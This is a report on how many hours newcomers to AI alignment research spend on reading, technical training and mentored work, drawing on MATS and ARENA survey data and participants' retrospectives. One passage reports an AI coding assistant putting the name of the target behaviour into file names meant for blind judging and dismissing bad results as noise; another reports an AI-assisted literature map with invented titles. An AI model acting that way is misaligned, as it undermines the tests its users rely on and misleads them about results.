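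Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied that the most common ideas weren't bad. He considered them reasonable directions and thought the mistake was to treat a whole research topic as a solution. Nicholas Kross, the programmer who was still trying to find funding in 2023, had come to the same view of his own ideas. He commented that someone role-playing Wentworth at a conference had helped turn him away from them and towards studying the main problems. If Hubinger is right, newcomers lack a sense of how large their ideas are, and they could learn that without abandoning them.

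Other commenters worried about what such training would do to the field. Radford Neal suggested that a standard objection might be wrong, and that newcomers used to hearing it from a mentor would be less likely to question it than if they had read it in a paper. Wentworth replied that for this reason he gave his trainees little feedback on their ideas and preferred them to criticise one another. Jan Kulveit, another researcher, thought too many people had already learned to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's terms. *Resources that I think new alignment researchers should know* raises a similar worry about reading lists, warning that a popular curriculum may get people thinking the same way as everyone else.

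Quintin Pope argued that the community dismisses potentially useful ideas too quickly and often for the wrong reasons. Wentworth replied that nobody can prove that an approach works or fails in so young a field, so ideas that seem unlikely to work should get attention from only one or two people. This is a sensible way to divide effort if experienced researchers can tell which ideas are unlikely to work.

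Events since 2022 are some evidence against their ability to do so. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that do alignment research, the most common of the ideas Wentworth considers bad. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix alignment failures in an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours and brought the model's alignment scores close to those of the finished version. On every failure that humans had also worked on, the agents outperformed the best human idea within hours.

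This does not refute Wentworth. Researchers had already described these failures and could score them, whereas he was worried about approaches that break as soon as something unexpected happens. But a newcomer who proposed this approach in 2022 and became convinced over the next few years that it was hopeless would have abandoned a direction that has since become productive. So his five-year estimate may partly reflect how long people take to agree with him. It is stronger evidence that newcomers start with similar proposals than of how long they take to improve on them.

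### Reading that MATS assigned

MATS's experience suggests that many people who have just joined a research programme do not welcome help with the literature, even if it takes up a lot of their time. yams and colleagues report that scholars rated compulsory reading lower than optional reading, and MATS had a similar result with discussion groups.

In the winter of 2023–24, MATS replaced the advanced alignment course it had been using with seven weekly discussions, which scholars attended unless they opted out. The topics included how AGI (artificial general intelligence) might arise, how hard alignment is and what governance could do about the risks. Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes and had a reading list. One scholar estimated that each week's session and reading took about half a day. At four hours per half day, the series would take about 28 hours.

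The median MATS scholar went to four of the seven discussion sessions. Afterwards, 51% said they would have preferred fewer sessions, and another 5.7% said many fewer. MATS decided to make the discussions opt-in for the next cohort.

Perhaps the literature takes little time to learn, and these scholars could pick up what they needed as they went along. Two of them said that informal conversation would have covered some of the material anyway. Alternatively, they may have spent that time before they arrived. MATS told applicants that its ideal candidate knew as much about AI safety as someone who had finished the AI Safety Fundamentals course. One scholar who got negative value from the groups found them "a bit basic" for people who already read LessWrong.

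The second interpretation explains more of what happened, including the complaint about the level and another scholar's request for more technical readings that people might not make the effort to understand on their own. It also fits the enthusiasm for a different course that winter, which covered material that participants still had to learn. In that course, Neel Nanda, who mentors interpretability researchers, ran reading groups on four papers alongside lectures and practical work. Fifteen people took part without a stipend, and many chose to attend even though they had no chance of a place in the research phase.

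Scholars still needed more time, however, since they reported a larger gain in breadth of knowledge than in technical depth or research taste. The scholar who gave the half-day figure also said that the half-day became much harder to spare as deadlines approached, and would have held more of the discussions at the start.

The gap between ratings of compulsory and optional reading may come mostly from who does the reading. Suppose five scholars already know the material and would rate it 3 out of 10, while five others need it and would rate it 7. If everyone has to read it, the average is 5. If it is optional and only those who need it read it, the average is 7, although nobody's opinion has changed. Making the reading optional saves the first five some hours, which is a good reason to do it, but the higher rating doesn't show that the reading became more useful to anyone.

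### Whether earlier knowledge of AI safety predicts performance

Mentors at MATS rate each fellow on AI safety knowledge, domain skill, research execution and commitment to the programme's mission. If knowing the literature in advance mattered a lot, applicants who had been involved with AI safety for longer should get better ratings. MATS's 2026 analyses of its selection process come close to testing this.

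MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares mentors' ratings of fellows with the fellows' applications. The application features explained 8% of the variation in ratings for the seventh cohort, 34% for the eighth and 26% for the ninth. (The analysis summarises this as under 25%, which doesn't match its own figures.) None of the features measures what an applicant knew about AI safety. The closest is a score for safety motivation, which reviewers gave the eighth and ninth cohorts along with scores for research independence, publications and technical execution. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* found that the four scores together explained 16% and 18% of the variation, so motivation alone may have explained very little.

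MATS asked applicants to its tenth cohort, in summer 2026, how long and in how many ways they had been involved with AI safety. MATS did not yet have mentors' ratings for that cohort, so its *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* looks at whether any mentor's team listed the applicant as someone it wanted. The figures below show how often each measure ranked a listed applicant above an unlisted one, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

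| What MATS measured | All applicants | Final-stage applicants for empirical work |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds of AI safety engagement | 52.5% | 51.8% |
| Years of engagement | 59.7% | 57.3% |
| Agreement with a reference ranking of AI risks | 64.6% | 61.2% |

Years of engagement helped the prediction a little, and the number of activities hardly helped at all. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that adding either measure to an applicant's overall score for research, technical and soft skills made no clear difference to the prediction.

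These results weakly support the idea that ability matters more than familiarity with the field. They show which applicants mentors wanted, not which ones did well. Years of engagement is also a poor measure of reading, since it ranks someone who has followed a podcast since 2021 above someone who has read papers every day for six months. Only 1,235 of about 2,200 applicants gave a usable answer about their years of engagement. Most MATS applicants have presumably done the basic reading, so the comparison mostly leaves out people who know nothing about the field.

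Even ratings for the 2026 cohort might not show how much fellows have read. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* shows that a single factor accounts for 60–69% of the variation in the four scores. A mentor who thinks highly of a fellow's research tends to give a high score for safety knowledge too, so it is hard to separate what a fellow has read from the mentor's overall opinion of them. In a summary of all 31 analyses, MATS (2026) advises against reading much into results from a single cohort.

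### Help from AI assistants

AI assistants should shorten this stage. Researchers in the 2022 workflow survey saw value in summaries because there were too many papers and posts to read, and Kirchner and colleagues had built prototypes for searching, summarising and comparing alignment articles. Today's models do all of this far better than GPT-3 did then, but there is little direct evidence of how many hours they save a newcomer.

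A test on AI agents hints at the value of the literature. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports how well agents made a model less sycophantic when one part of their set-up was removed at a time. The agents closed 29.4% of the remaining gap with a literature review and 20.7% without one. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each result comes from one run, and the baseline in a separate comparison was 23.3% rather than 29.4%. If both baselines describe the complete set-up, two runs of the same set-up differed by nearly as much as the effect of the review.

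*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a map of the field, shows a risk of using AI to digest the literature. Its compilers used a language model to help filter and sort more than 3,000 links, then curated the results by hand. A member of one of the listed organisations pointed out in a comment that the organisation's entry had three real links with invented titles and cited a critique that didn't seem to exist, with a placeholder for a link. The commenter did not know how many other entries had similar errors.

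An expert immediately spots a critique that an AI assistant has made up, but a newcomer may spend an afternoon looking for it or, worse, believe it. So assistants probably save newcomers more time on finding papers than on understanding them, since a newcomer can check that a paper exists in a few seconds but has to read it to check a summary properly.

### An estimate for 430 hours

These figures give a rough estimate of how much of a period like Bailey's goes to the literature. In the low case, a newcomer takes one introductory course, uses other people's maps, and spends 10% of the remaining time reading. The high case adds a second course as long as MATS's seven discussions and 40 hours of searching, the time it took to compile the 2022 list, and raises reading to 20% of the remaining time. The percentages come from the two researchers in the workflow survey.

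| Part | Low (hours) | High (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory course, including discussion | 30 | 30 |
| Second course or discussion series | 0 | 28 |
| Searching for relevant work | 0 | 40 |
| Other reading | 40 | 66 |
| Total | 70 | 164 |
| Share of 430 hours | 16% | 38% |

At Bailey's pace of 20 hours a week, that is between three and a half and eight weeks out of five months. He was probably nearer the high case, since he took two courses and read several long series. The total depends most on the reading percentage, which has the weakest evidence. If a newcomer spends 30% of the leftover time reading instead of 20%, the high case rises to 198 hours, or 46% of the working time.

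As a check, the senior developer who regretted reading too much recommends spending 60% of the time on theory, or 258 of 430 hours. That probably includes mathematics and machine learning, so the alignment literature alone should take less. The estimate applies to people heading for empirical work. Connectors would need many more hours, but nobody has reported enough about how they spend their time to estimate how many.

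The table leaves out the time people lose by not reading. *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* advises newcomers not to wait until they have read everything, since it is easier to have fresh ideas before absorbing everybody else's. But it also warns against starting projects of three months or more without a clear idea of how the work would help. At 20 hours a week, a three-month project takes about 260 hours, more than all the reading in the high case. Thirty hours of reading would save time overall if it lowered the chance of one such wasted project by 12 percentage points, so an introductory course looks worthwhile even for someone in a hurry. The next 100 hours are harder to justify this way, because they would have to lower the chance by a further 38 points, and a failed project usually teaches its author something too.

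## Time spent learning technical skills

Empirical alignment research is mostly programming. For example, a researcher who suspects that a model is hiding something has to load the model, change its input or internal values, run it many times and decide whether any difference is real. According to 80,000 Hours, people in technical safety will probably need some coding, mathematics and deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks). It ranks mathematics well below programming and practical machine learning.

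### What there is to learn

The mathematics comes from linear algebra, calculus and probability. Neural networks compute by multiplying large grids of numbers, which is linear algebra. Training uses calculus to find how to adjust those numbers to reduce the model's errors. Probability is useful because a language model outputs probabilities for the next piece of text, and because experimenters need to tell a real effect from chance. Neel Nanda and Jess Smith's guide to interpretability skills lists linear algebra first, but they think people "wildly overestimate" what they need. Bailey came to the same view when he dropped many of the prerequisites he had planned to study.

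MATS weighted the skills in much the same order when it ranked applicants for empirical work in summer 2026. According to MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026), research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Within technical execution, machine learning engineering counted for 50%, software engineering for 30% and mathematics for 20%, so mathematics made up 7% of the total score and the two kinds of engineering 28%.

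Interpretability shows what running experiments involves in practice. In Neel Nanda's *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, last updated in September 2025, a beginner should be able to code four techniques on a small model:

- Activation patching copies internal values from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another, to find out which values change the answer.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for a concept, such as whether a statement is true, in the model's internal values.
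- A sparse autoencoder splits those values into features that a person may be able to interpret. Beginners only need to use one, not train one.
- Maximum activating examples are the texts that produce the strongest response in one part of the model.

One of Nanda's exercises illustrates the technical level. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, feeds them to a small model, and subtracts the average internal values for the sad prompts from those for the happy ones. Adding the difference to the small model's internal values as it writes should make its text more cheerful, and another language model can score the effect.

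How well someone has to program depends on the role. According to Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), people who carry out other people's projects need strong programming skills and moderate research taste, while people who lead empirical projects need strong research taste and moderate programming skills.

Theoretical researchers may write very little code, because they mostly reason about algorithms and prove theorems. Rogers-Smith thinks it a good sign if someone could have got into a top PhD programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science by aiming for one as an undergraduate. If that is roughly the bar, most of a theorist's technical training happens during a degree, before the points from which training time is usually counted. To test fit, he suggests reading about one topic for 50 hours and then spending 50 hours trying to say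 something new about it. The test shows whether someone enjoys the work, so its 100 hours don't indicate how long training takes. He says he knows little about theoretical work, and the durations below are all for empirical skills.

### How long courses and guides allow

Most estimates for people who can already program come to between 200 and 400 focused hours.

The lowest and oldest estimate comes from 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), which Catherine Olsson, then an engineer at Google Brain, wrote for software engineers good enough to pass a Google interview. She expected that, after learning the basics, they would need at least 200 hours of focused work to learn to implement and debug machine-learning algorithms.

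Her main example is Daniel Ziegler, who in January 2018 asked Dario Amodei, then the leader of OpenAI's safety team, what he should learn. Ziegler then spent about six full-time weeks studying deep reinforcement learning with a housemate. They read 20 to 30 papers, spending roughly an hour and a half reading each one and half an hour discussing it. They also implemented a handful of important algorithms, which took 2 to 10 days each. If they worked 40 hours a week, they spent 40 to 60 of their roughly 240 hours on the papers and most of the rest writing and fixing code. Ziegler got a job on the safety team, though he later wished he had spent a little more time on the concepts and mathematics.

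80,000 Hours presents Ziegler's six weeks of study as an alternative to a PhD that might have taken six years. He had just left that PhD, in machine learning at Stanford, although Olsson describes his machine-learning knowledge as basic. A future colleague had also advised him on exactly what to study. His case shows how little study a well-placed engineer needed in 2018, but few newcomers start with those advantages.

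Nanda advises people who know basic Python and introductory machine learning to spend at most a month, or about 200 working hours, on the basics. He then recommends two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, followed by sprints of one to two weeks. He warns against the common academic habit of reading papers for months before writing any code. His figures are for interpretability and are probably low for other kinds of alignment research, because he considers interpretability unusually easy to learn alone. It has plenty of teaching material, needs little computing power, and gives quick feedback.

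ARENA teaches a similar range of skills in five weeks. The first week, which is optional, covers neural networks and PyTorch. The next three cover interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, and participants spend the last week on their own project. ARENA's second course took six weeks and also covered training at scale. The course in May and June 2026 still took five weeks even though ARENA had added a good deal of material, so the course's length is a poor measure of how much there is to learn.

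Participants rated their own skills at the start and end of both 2026 courses, on a scale from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert).

| Skill | January–February, 29 people | May–June, 26 people |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 6.2 → 8.7 | 5.7 → 8.0 |
| PyTorch | 4.9 → 7.4 | 4.3 → 7.0 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
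| Evaluations | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |
| Building a DQN agent, a standard reinforcement learning exercise | 6.1 → 9.3 | 3.3 → 7.9 |

Participants probably learned a lot, but their self-ratings can't be taken literally. The January group rated itself 3.3 points higher on interpretability after one week of teaching on it. After a full research programme in the winter of 2023–24, MATS scholars thought the depth of their technical skills had improved by only 1.5 points out of 10. Beginners seem to judge themselves against the course they have just taken, while people doing research have a better idea of what an expert knows. The rating for building an agent is more believable because participants had just built one.

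Participants in the January ARENA course estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them about 9.4 weeks on average, and those in the May course estimated 9.6. By their estimates, the course roughly halves the time. The January group thought they would have needed 3.2 weeks for interpretability and 3.0 for reinforcement learning, and ARENA taught each in one week.

Participants' estimates of how long self-study would take, which averaged 9.6 weeks, are guesses about something they had not tried, made on the last day of a course they had greatly enjoyed. The average also makes studying alone look better than it is, because it doesn't account for people who would have given up halfway. One participant in ARENA's May course said that its main benefit was the structure and motivation "for it to actually happen", more than the speed. Six of the 26 respondents still found five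 weeks too short, mostly because they wanted more time to go back over the material.

People who can't leave a job or a degree need longer. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a part-time technical programme that takes 14 weeks, nearly three times as long as ARENA.

The table below converts the estimates to hours. It assumes a 40-hour week, except for Nanda, who counts a working month as 200 hours.

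| Estimate | Who it is for | Focused hours | Weeks at 20 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum in the 80,000 Hours guide | Strong software engineers who know the basics | 200 | 10 |
| Ziegler's preparation | A strong engineer who had left a PhD | 240 | 12 |
| Nanda's basics and small projects | People with Python and introductory machine learning | 290–385 | 15–19 |
| ARENA in person | Selected applicants who program well | 200 | 10 |
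| ARENA participants' guess for studying alone | The same people | about 380 | 19 |

At Bailey's pace of 20 hours a week, the technical part would take between two and a half and four and a half months.

In the 80,000 Hours guide, the next step after those 200 or more hours is to apply for jobs. How close the other estimates come to a job depends on the employer. In 2022 a member of staff at Redwood Research, a non-profit that does empirical safety work, told Rogers-Smith that anyone who could implement a transformer in PyTorch should probably already be talking to them. ARENA participants in May 2026 rated their confidence at building a simple one at 9.2 out of 10 by the end. Andy Jones of Anthropic set a much harder test, which was whether the person could write a new feature for a major machine-learning library, or fix a serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work. (Jones was describing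 people whom Anthropic would hire at once, not everyone who could learn to do the job.)

Nanda likewise warns that his curriculum is often enough for an academic lab, but most companies expect much better engineering because their researchers share a large codebase with hundreds of others. He says those skills take much longer to learn. The employers whom John Teichman interviewed for MATS in late 2025 also wanted people who could navigate a large codebase quickly and knew when code had to last. They suggested that fellows practise by contributing to a large codebase, which a newcomer working alone on small models can't easily do.

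### What an earlier career saves

Experienced software engineers have already done the slowest part of this training. Rogers-Smith quotes Anthropic's view that a long history of writing code is the hard part, while "ML is the easy bit, we can teach that." When yams and colleagues mention six months or more of upskilling for hires from outside the field, they also assume a successful earlier career.

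An ordinary job shortens technical training more than it shortens the other parts of becoming an alignment researcher, because coding skills transfer between fields. Somebody who has spent five years finding bugs in payment software can use the same habits to debug a training run. But they won't have learned on the job which alignment proposals people have already abandoned, and their managers can't vouch for their judgement about research.

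MATS's 2026 formula for scoring applicants discounts research experience that is less relevant to the projects they applied for, but it doesn't discount technical execution. It multiplies an applicant's research score by 1.0 if their experience is directly relevant, by 0.85 if it is in a neighbouring area and by 0.6 if it is in a distant one. A biologist in a distant area whose research deserves 8 out of 10 would therefore get 4.8. This lowers her overall score by 1.6 points, and she would need 4.6 more points out of 10 for technical execution to make up the difference. The formula reflects what MATS values in applicants, which may differ from how fast they learn.

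The two ARENA courses of 2026 give a little direct evidence on how background affects learning speed. In January, 7 of the 29 participants had worked as software engineers for at least a year, and 7 had PhDs or were working on them. In May, only 4 of 26 had a year or more of engineering work, while 12 had PhDs or were working on them, some in distant fields such as epidemiology and particle physics. The January group estimated that learning the fundamentals alone would have taken 1.6 weeks, and the May group estimated 2.6. The difference fits the idea that engineering experience helps more than research in another field. But the January group had only three more engineers, and the two groups may have guessed differently for other reasons.

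People without such a career spend most of their time becoming good programmers, much of it on things that don't look like alignment. 80,000 Hours recommends a quantitative degree, then usually a software job at a large technology company or a promising start-up, and says that the best way to become a good machine learning engineer is to work as one. It estimates that skilling up takes "possibly several years", though it has seen exceptionally talented people move over from other quantitative fields in under a year. Olsson's 200 hours begin at about the point where this longer path ends, so the two estimates are compatible.

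Mathematicians and physicists are somewhere in between. They usually have all the mathematics they need and some programming experience, but may never have worked on software that other people depend on. Nanda adds that researchers from other fields should expect to relearn some of their instincts, even if they pick things up faster.

### Programming tests

Programmes can test programming skill cheaply, and the results give some idea of how much of it successful applicants already have. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS paid the testing company CodeSignal to test applicants for empirical projects on general programming, not machine learning. MATS could afford to test only 20–32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors read the applications first and chose whom to test.

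Of the scholars MATS accepted, 40% had a perfect score of 600, compared with 15% of applicants. If both figures refer to people who took the test, an applicant with a perfect score was nearly four times as likely to get in as one without. Two mentors took most of the scholars with lower scores. One of them turned down an applicant with a perfect score and later wished the applicants had more programming experience.

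MATS has since checked whether people with high scores go on to do better. Its 2026 analysis covers the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts, which all took the same CodeSignal test. MATS first measured how often an accepted applicant had scored higher than a rejected one, which would happen half the time by chance. It then correlated fellows' scores with mentors' ratings of their work. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores and ratings put fellows in the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship between the two.

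| Cohort | Accepted applicant scored higher | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 71% | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8.0 | 70% | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9.0 | 78% | +0.02 | 71 |

(The introduction to the analysis gives 77% for the eighth cohort, which doesn't match its table.) With about 70 fellows, a correlation has to be larger than roughly 0.24 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and none of the three is that large. MATS calls the test's failure to predict mentors' ratings a robust finding and considers it significant evidence against using the scores to select the next cohort.

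That goes further than the data allow, because mentors rated only the people who got in. Suppose coding and research ability matter equally, and a programme admits people whose two scores add up to 12. A fellow with 9 for coding and 3 for research would do about as well as one with 4 for coding and 8 for research, so coding scores would predict nothing among fellows, even though coding matters as much as research. Someone with 4 for coding and 3 for research might have struggled badly, but would not have been admitted. The ratings for commitment to MATS's mission fit this explanation. They tended to be lower for fellows with higher test scores in all three cohorts (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14), as one would expect if some weaker programmers got in because they cared more about AI safety.

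The test may therefore still help identify people who can't program well enough. The results suggest stopping general programming practice after reaching the level needed for admission, since more practice doesn't seem to impress mentors. Rogers-Smith advises practising coding puzzles to get into a bootcamp. These puzzles have little to do with training or probing a model, so some of that practice helps only with the application.

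### AI coding tools

Newcomers today can ask an AI assistant for a first version of the kind of algorithms that Ziegler and his housemate wrote and debugged themselves, which must save some time. In September 2025 Nanda wrote that his MATS scholars from six months earlier had been strikingly better than those from twelve months earlier, and he gave better language models much of the credit. One scholar had taken a day to build a working AI agent for comparing two models. But Nanda may also have had stronger applicants to choose from, as applications to MATS rose from 429 for winter 2023–24 to about 2,200 for summer 2026.

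Nanda also now expects beginners to do less unaided. They can rely on an assistant and look things up while coding, as long as they can correctly explain the core of each technique. By that standard, a beginner can finish the basics without the debugging practice that took up most of Ziegler's six weeks.

The employers Teichman interviewed for MATS thought that experienced engineers gain far more from AI coding assistants. A senior engineer notices when an assistant has designed something badly and tells it what to change. A junior engineer often accepts the code and builds on it until someone has to rewrite it all. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people who could judge research directions and manage AI systems. Most of the interviewees were senior themselves, so they might be expected to rate seniority highly.

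Some of what they predicted has already begun. Claude Sonnet 5 has tried out fixes for the alignment failures of a stronger model, the kind of work junior researchers used to learn on. The 2026 ARENA ratings are weaker evidence of how fast people learn with AI tools. Participants who could have used an assistant at home still thought they would need more than nine weeks alone, but ARENA did not report how much AI help they were assuming.

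AI coding assistants probably shorten the time to a first small experiment but lengthen the time to a first job. As an invented example, suppose a software engineer used to need 200 hours to learn to implement standard algorithms, which was enough for a junior post. With an assistant, she learns this in 100 hours. But employers now have assistants too and want someone who can tell good code from bad. Learning that takes her another 250 hours of reading, breaking and repairing code, so she needs 350 hours in total to be employable.

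How a learner uses an AI assistant also matters. Nanda suggests describing a technique to a language model and asking what is wrong with the description. He recommends pretending that someone else wrote it, so that flattering feedback is less likely. He also passes on a former scholar's tip to have a model write exercises, with empty functions for the learner to fill in and tests to check them. Both methods leave the thinking to the learner. A fair trial of AI tools would give half of a group of beginners an assistant for a month, then ask everyone to find the faults in unfamiliar code without AI help.

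If employers do hire fewer people for junior technical work, newcomers without an earlier career in software will be hurt most. They can follow the advice to become a good engineer by working as one only if someone will hire them while they are still learning.

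## Time spent working under a mentor, and waiting for a place

Reading and coding practice can take a newcomer as far as running a small experiment. After that, most look for a mentor, who can help them choose a question, correct their mistakes early and vouch for them to employers. Far more people want a mentor than can get one, so newcomers also spend time waiting for a place, which teaches them very little.

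### What a mentor adds

Mentors differ in how much of a scholar's research direction they decide. Rocket, Gil and colleagues found that in MATS's summer 2023 programme about a quarter of scholars had total control over their direction. Another quarter worked on a project that their mentor had assigned or offered in a list, and the rest were somewhere in between. An assigned project can save a lot of time at the start, since people like Jay Bailey spent months finding out which kind of research suited them, and it may lead to an earlier first publication. But employers want people who can choose projects without help, and scholars who never choose one get little practice at it, so they may not become independent any sooner.

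Regular meetings with a mentor limit how much work a mistake can spoil. Suppose a newcomer sets up an experiment wrongly at a random point between two meetings, and nobody notices until the next one. The mistake wastes two and a half working days on average if meetings are weekly, and about eleven if they are monthly. Someone working alone may not discover the mistake until a reviewer rejects the paper. For summer 2025, MATS told applicants to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor and more frequent messages, which can shorten the delay further.

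References seem to do more to get people into a programme than to show how well they will do there. MATS found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation was more closely linked to selection than any other kind. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that in the ninth cohort, mentors rated the 32 fellows with such a reference 7.65 out of 10 on average, and the other 54 fellows 7.31. Having such a reference did not improve predictions of these ratings once the analyst accounted for reviewers' scores of the applications.

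### One fellow's 12 weeks

Boyd Kane's *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* (2026) describes in detail his research phase at MATS from January to March 2026, when Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic mentored him. The phase lasted 12 weeks, but MATS went back to ten for the cohort that began on 28 September 2026. Kane arrived with no PhD, no formal research experience and no first-author paper at a leading conference, and he had never used a GPU, the kind of chip on which researchers train models.

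Kane and his teammate spent about five of the 12 weeks running small experiments to find a project they were excited about. He thinks most other teams took no more than two weeks. *Starting up this blog again (MATS)* (2024) is by a scholar who had studied interpretability for several months and still had five possible projects a few days before the winter 2023–24 programme began. Neel Nanda's scholars that winter had a head start because they continued projects from a two-week sprint he had used to select them.

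Kane and his teammate met with their mentors once a week for just under an hour to present their results and plan the next week's work. Over 12 weeks, that is less than 12 hours of scheduled meetings. In these meetings, Kane sometimes learned that he had spent a whole day on something that could never have worked. His mentors were busy with their own jobs between meetings, so he advises answering a mentor's message immediately, while the mentor is still free.

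He also learned to run experiments faster. At first he ran them overnight, taking eight hours on two GPUs. Then he realised that 32 GPUs would finish the same work in half an hour, using the same total GPU time, so he could try several ideas in a day. MATS made this possible by budgeting $1,000 a week for each fellow's computing, and Kane and his teammate requested another $3,000. Before MATS, he had assumed he could pay for his experiments out of his salary, but he now thinks this is largely impossible. Some of what a newcomer gains under a mentor is therefore funding for computing.

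Kane used AI assistants for all his coding, and his experience suggests that they don't yet replace a mentor's corrections. When he asked Claude to have other AI agents judge a dataset without knowing what behaviour it contained, Claude often put the name of the behaviour in the file name. It also dismissed bad results as noise. Kane could supervise two large experiments at once, but when he tried four, all of them had serious logical flaws. He did not try other companies' models, and newer models may do better.

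Other fellows also saved him time. He says he would have pursued two good ideas if he had not heard over dinner that other people were already working on them. This wasn't secret, but a newcomer reading alone could not have found it out.

Kane wrote that most fellows worked 10 to 12 hours a day on weekdays and another 2 to 8 over the weekend. Over 12 weeks, that comes to between 620 and 820 hours, compared with 480 at 40 hours a week. Most of the fellows he has since spoken to disagreed and told him he had worked longer hours than average. If his own hours were anywhere near that high, he did at least four or five months of ordinary full-time work in three.

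He put off applying for jobs until the extension. Applying would have taken at least a day a week, and he thought a good paper and a strong reference from his mentors would improve his chances more than applying earlier. When he wrote, he and his co-author had submitted a paper to NeurIPS. He did not yet have a research job and was about to continue the research in London. He guesses that 10–15% of his cohort received job offers during the programme or shortly afterwards.

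Results can take months to appear even when a project goes well. Adrià Garriga-Alonso first mentored at MATS in winter 2023–24. *Ophiology or how the Mamba architecture works*, which Danielle and Paulo wrote for MATS under him, explains Mamba, a type of language model that differs from the usual transformer. This was groundwork for tracing how the model identifies who receives something in a sentence. The full study, *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), came out in July, four months after that winter's research phase ended.

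### Ratings from the winter of 2023–24

MATS's fullest published set of ratings covers the research phase from 8 January to 15 March 2024, which had 63 scholars. The scholars estimated how much time their mentors spent communicating with them each week. The median was 2 hours, and the average was 3 because a few mentors spent far more. Over ten weeks, the median adds up to 20 hours, or 5% of about 400 hours of work.

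The quality of this contact varied a lot. One remote scholar had a weekly meeting of 20 to 30 minutes towards the end and got almost no help between meetings. Another had a mentor who read daily updates, sent ideas several times a week and helped write the paper. The records would list both as having done ten weeks of mentored research.

Scholars rated their mentors 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38% called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS. A quarter of respondents did not choose a most valuable part, so about half of those who did chose mentorship. Among the scholars who did not put mentorship first, 50% chose their fellow scholars. Rocket and colleagues had asked a different question in summer 2023, and 61% of scholars said that at least half the value of MATS came from their mentor.

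MATS asked scholars to rate themselves on four scales from 1 to 10 at the start and end of the ten weeks. Mentors rated them on the same scales halfway through.

| Quality | Scholars' average gain | Mentors' average rating | What the scale meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | +1.93 | 6.9 | 1 is a complete novice; 10 is fluent in every major organisation's research agenda |
| Depth of technical skill | +1.53 | 7.4 | 5 is average for a researcher in that area; 10 is world class |
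| Research taste | +1.35 | 7.2 | 1 needs a lot of guidance; 8 can usually find and pursue good directions independently; 10 could lead a team |
| Theory of change (how the research would reduce the risk) | +1.25 | 7.0 | 1 has no picture of AI development behind their plans; 10 has a well-developed one |

The research taste scale is the most useful for estimating time, because a score of 8 is close to this report's definition of independence. At 5, a scholar can tell when they are stuck but may not find a better direction. A scholar who gained 1.35 points every ten weeks would take about 22 weeks to get from 5 to 8, or about six weeks starting from the mentors' average rating of 7.2. Both estimates are unreliable, because the last point may be much harder to gain than the first, and mentors tended to rate scholars' breadth and depth higher than the scholars did.

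Mentors also predicted what 56 of the scholars could achieve within a year. They thought 43 (77%) could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 23 (41%) could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI lab, and 9 (16%) could found a new safety research organisation. These were outcomes the mentors found likely "if they wanted to", so a mentor could be right about a scholar who never wrote the paper.

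Later results suggest that the mentors were still too optimistic. Two years on, MATS's tracker showed a publication of any kind for only 65% of the fellows listed under this cohort, and MATS's follow-up of the extension found no clear case of anyone joining a frontier lab as planned. The mentors may have judged correctly that these scholars were good enough but not allowed for how few jobs there were.

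### Obstacles that shrank and obstacles that remained

MATS asked scholars at the start and end of the programme what obstacles they faced to a successful career in AI safety. The obstacles that shrank most were a lack of mentorship, a lack of collaborators, inexperience with a particular research agenda, and difficulty writing grant proposals. MATS directly provides mentorship and collaborators. The median scholar also gained five professional contacts and five people they could ask to collaborate.

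The change in scholars' confidence about grant writing is easier to trace to a particular part of the programme. Halfway through, every scholar had to write a research plan modelled on an application to the Long-Term Future Fund, and many then used it to apply for extension funding. At the start, 69% felt unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident. The fund supported 30 of the 42 scholars (71%) who applied to it for the extension, compared with about 19% of all applications in roughly the same period, so the scholars were either unusually strong applicants or had unusually good help and references.

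Publication record was still the most common obstacle at the end of the winter programme, when more than 60% of scholars named it. In summer 2023 the figure was 75%. The problem had become more common during the summer programme but became less common during the winter one. MATS thinks the winter scholars stuck more deliberately to projects they could publish.

Funding became a bigger obstacle over the ten weeks. MATS points out that scholars had just received a grant when they first answered, so they were not thinking about money. By March 2024 the stipend was ending, and most scholars had neither a job nor a finished paper. They had become better researchers, but they needed to find funding to continue.

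### How much the ratings can show

The ratings have no comparison group, so we can't tell how much scholars learned from their mentors and how much they would have learned anyway. MATS asked scholars what they would probably have done that winter without the programme. Independent alignment research without a mentor made up 24% of the answers, alignment research with a mentor 13%, and classes 13%. So up to half of the cohort would have spent the winter learning something relevant. If a scholar working alone would have gained 0.8 points in research taste (an invented figure), the mentor and the rest of MATS would have added only about 0.55 of the 1.35-point gain.

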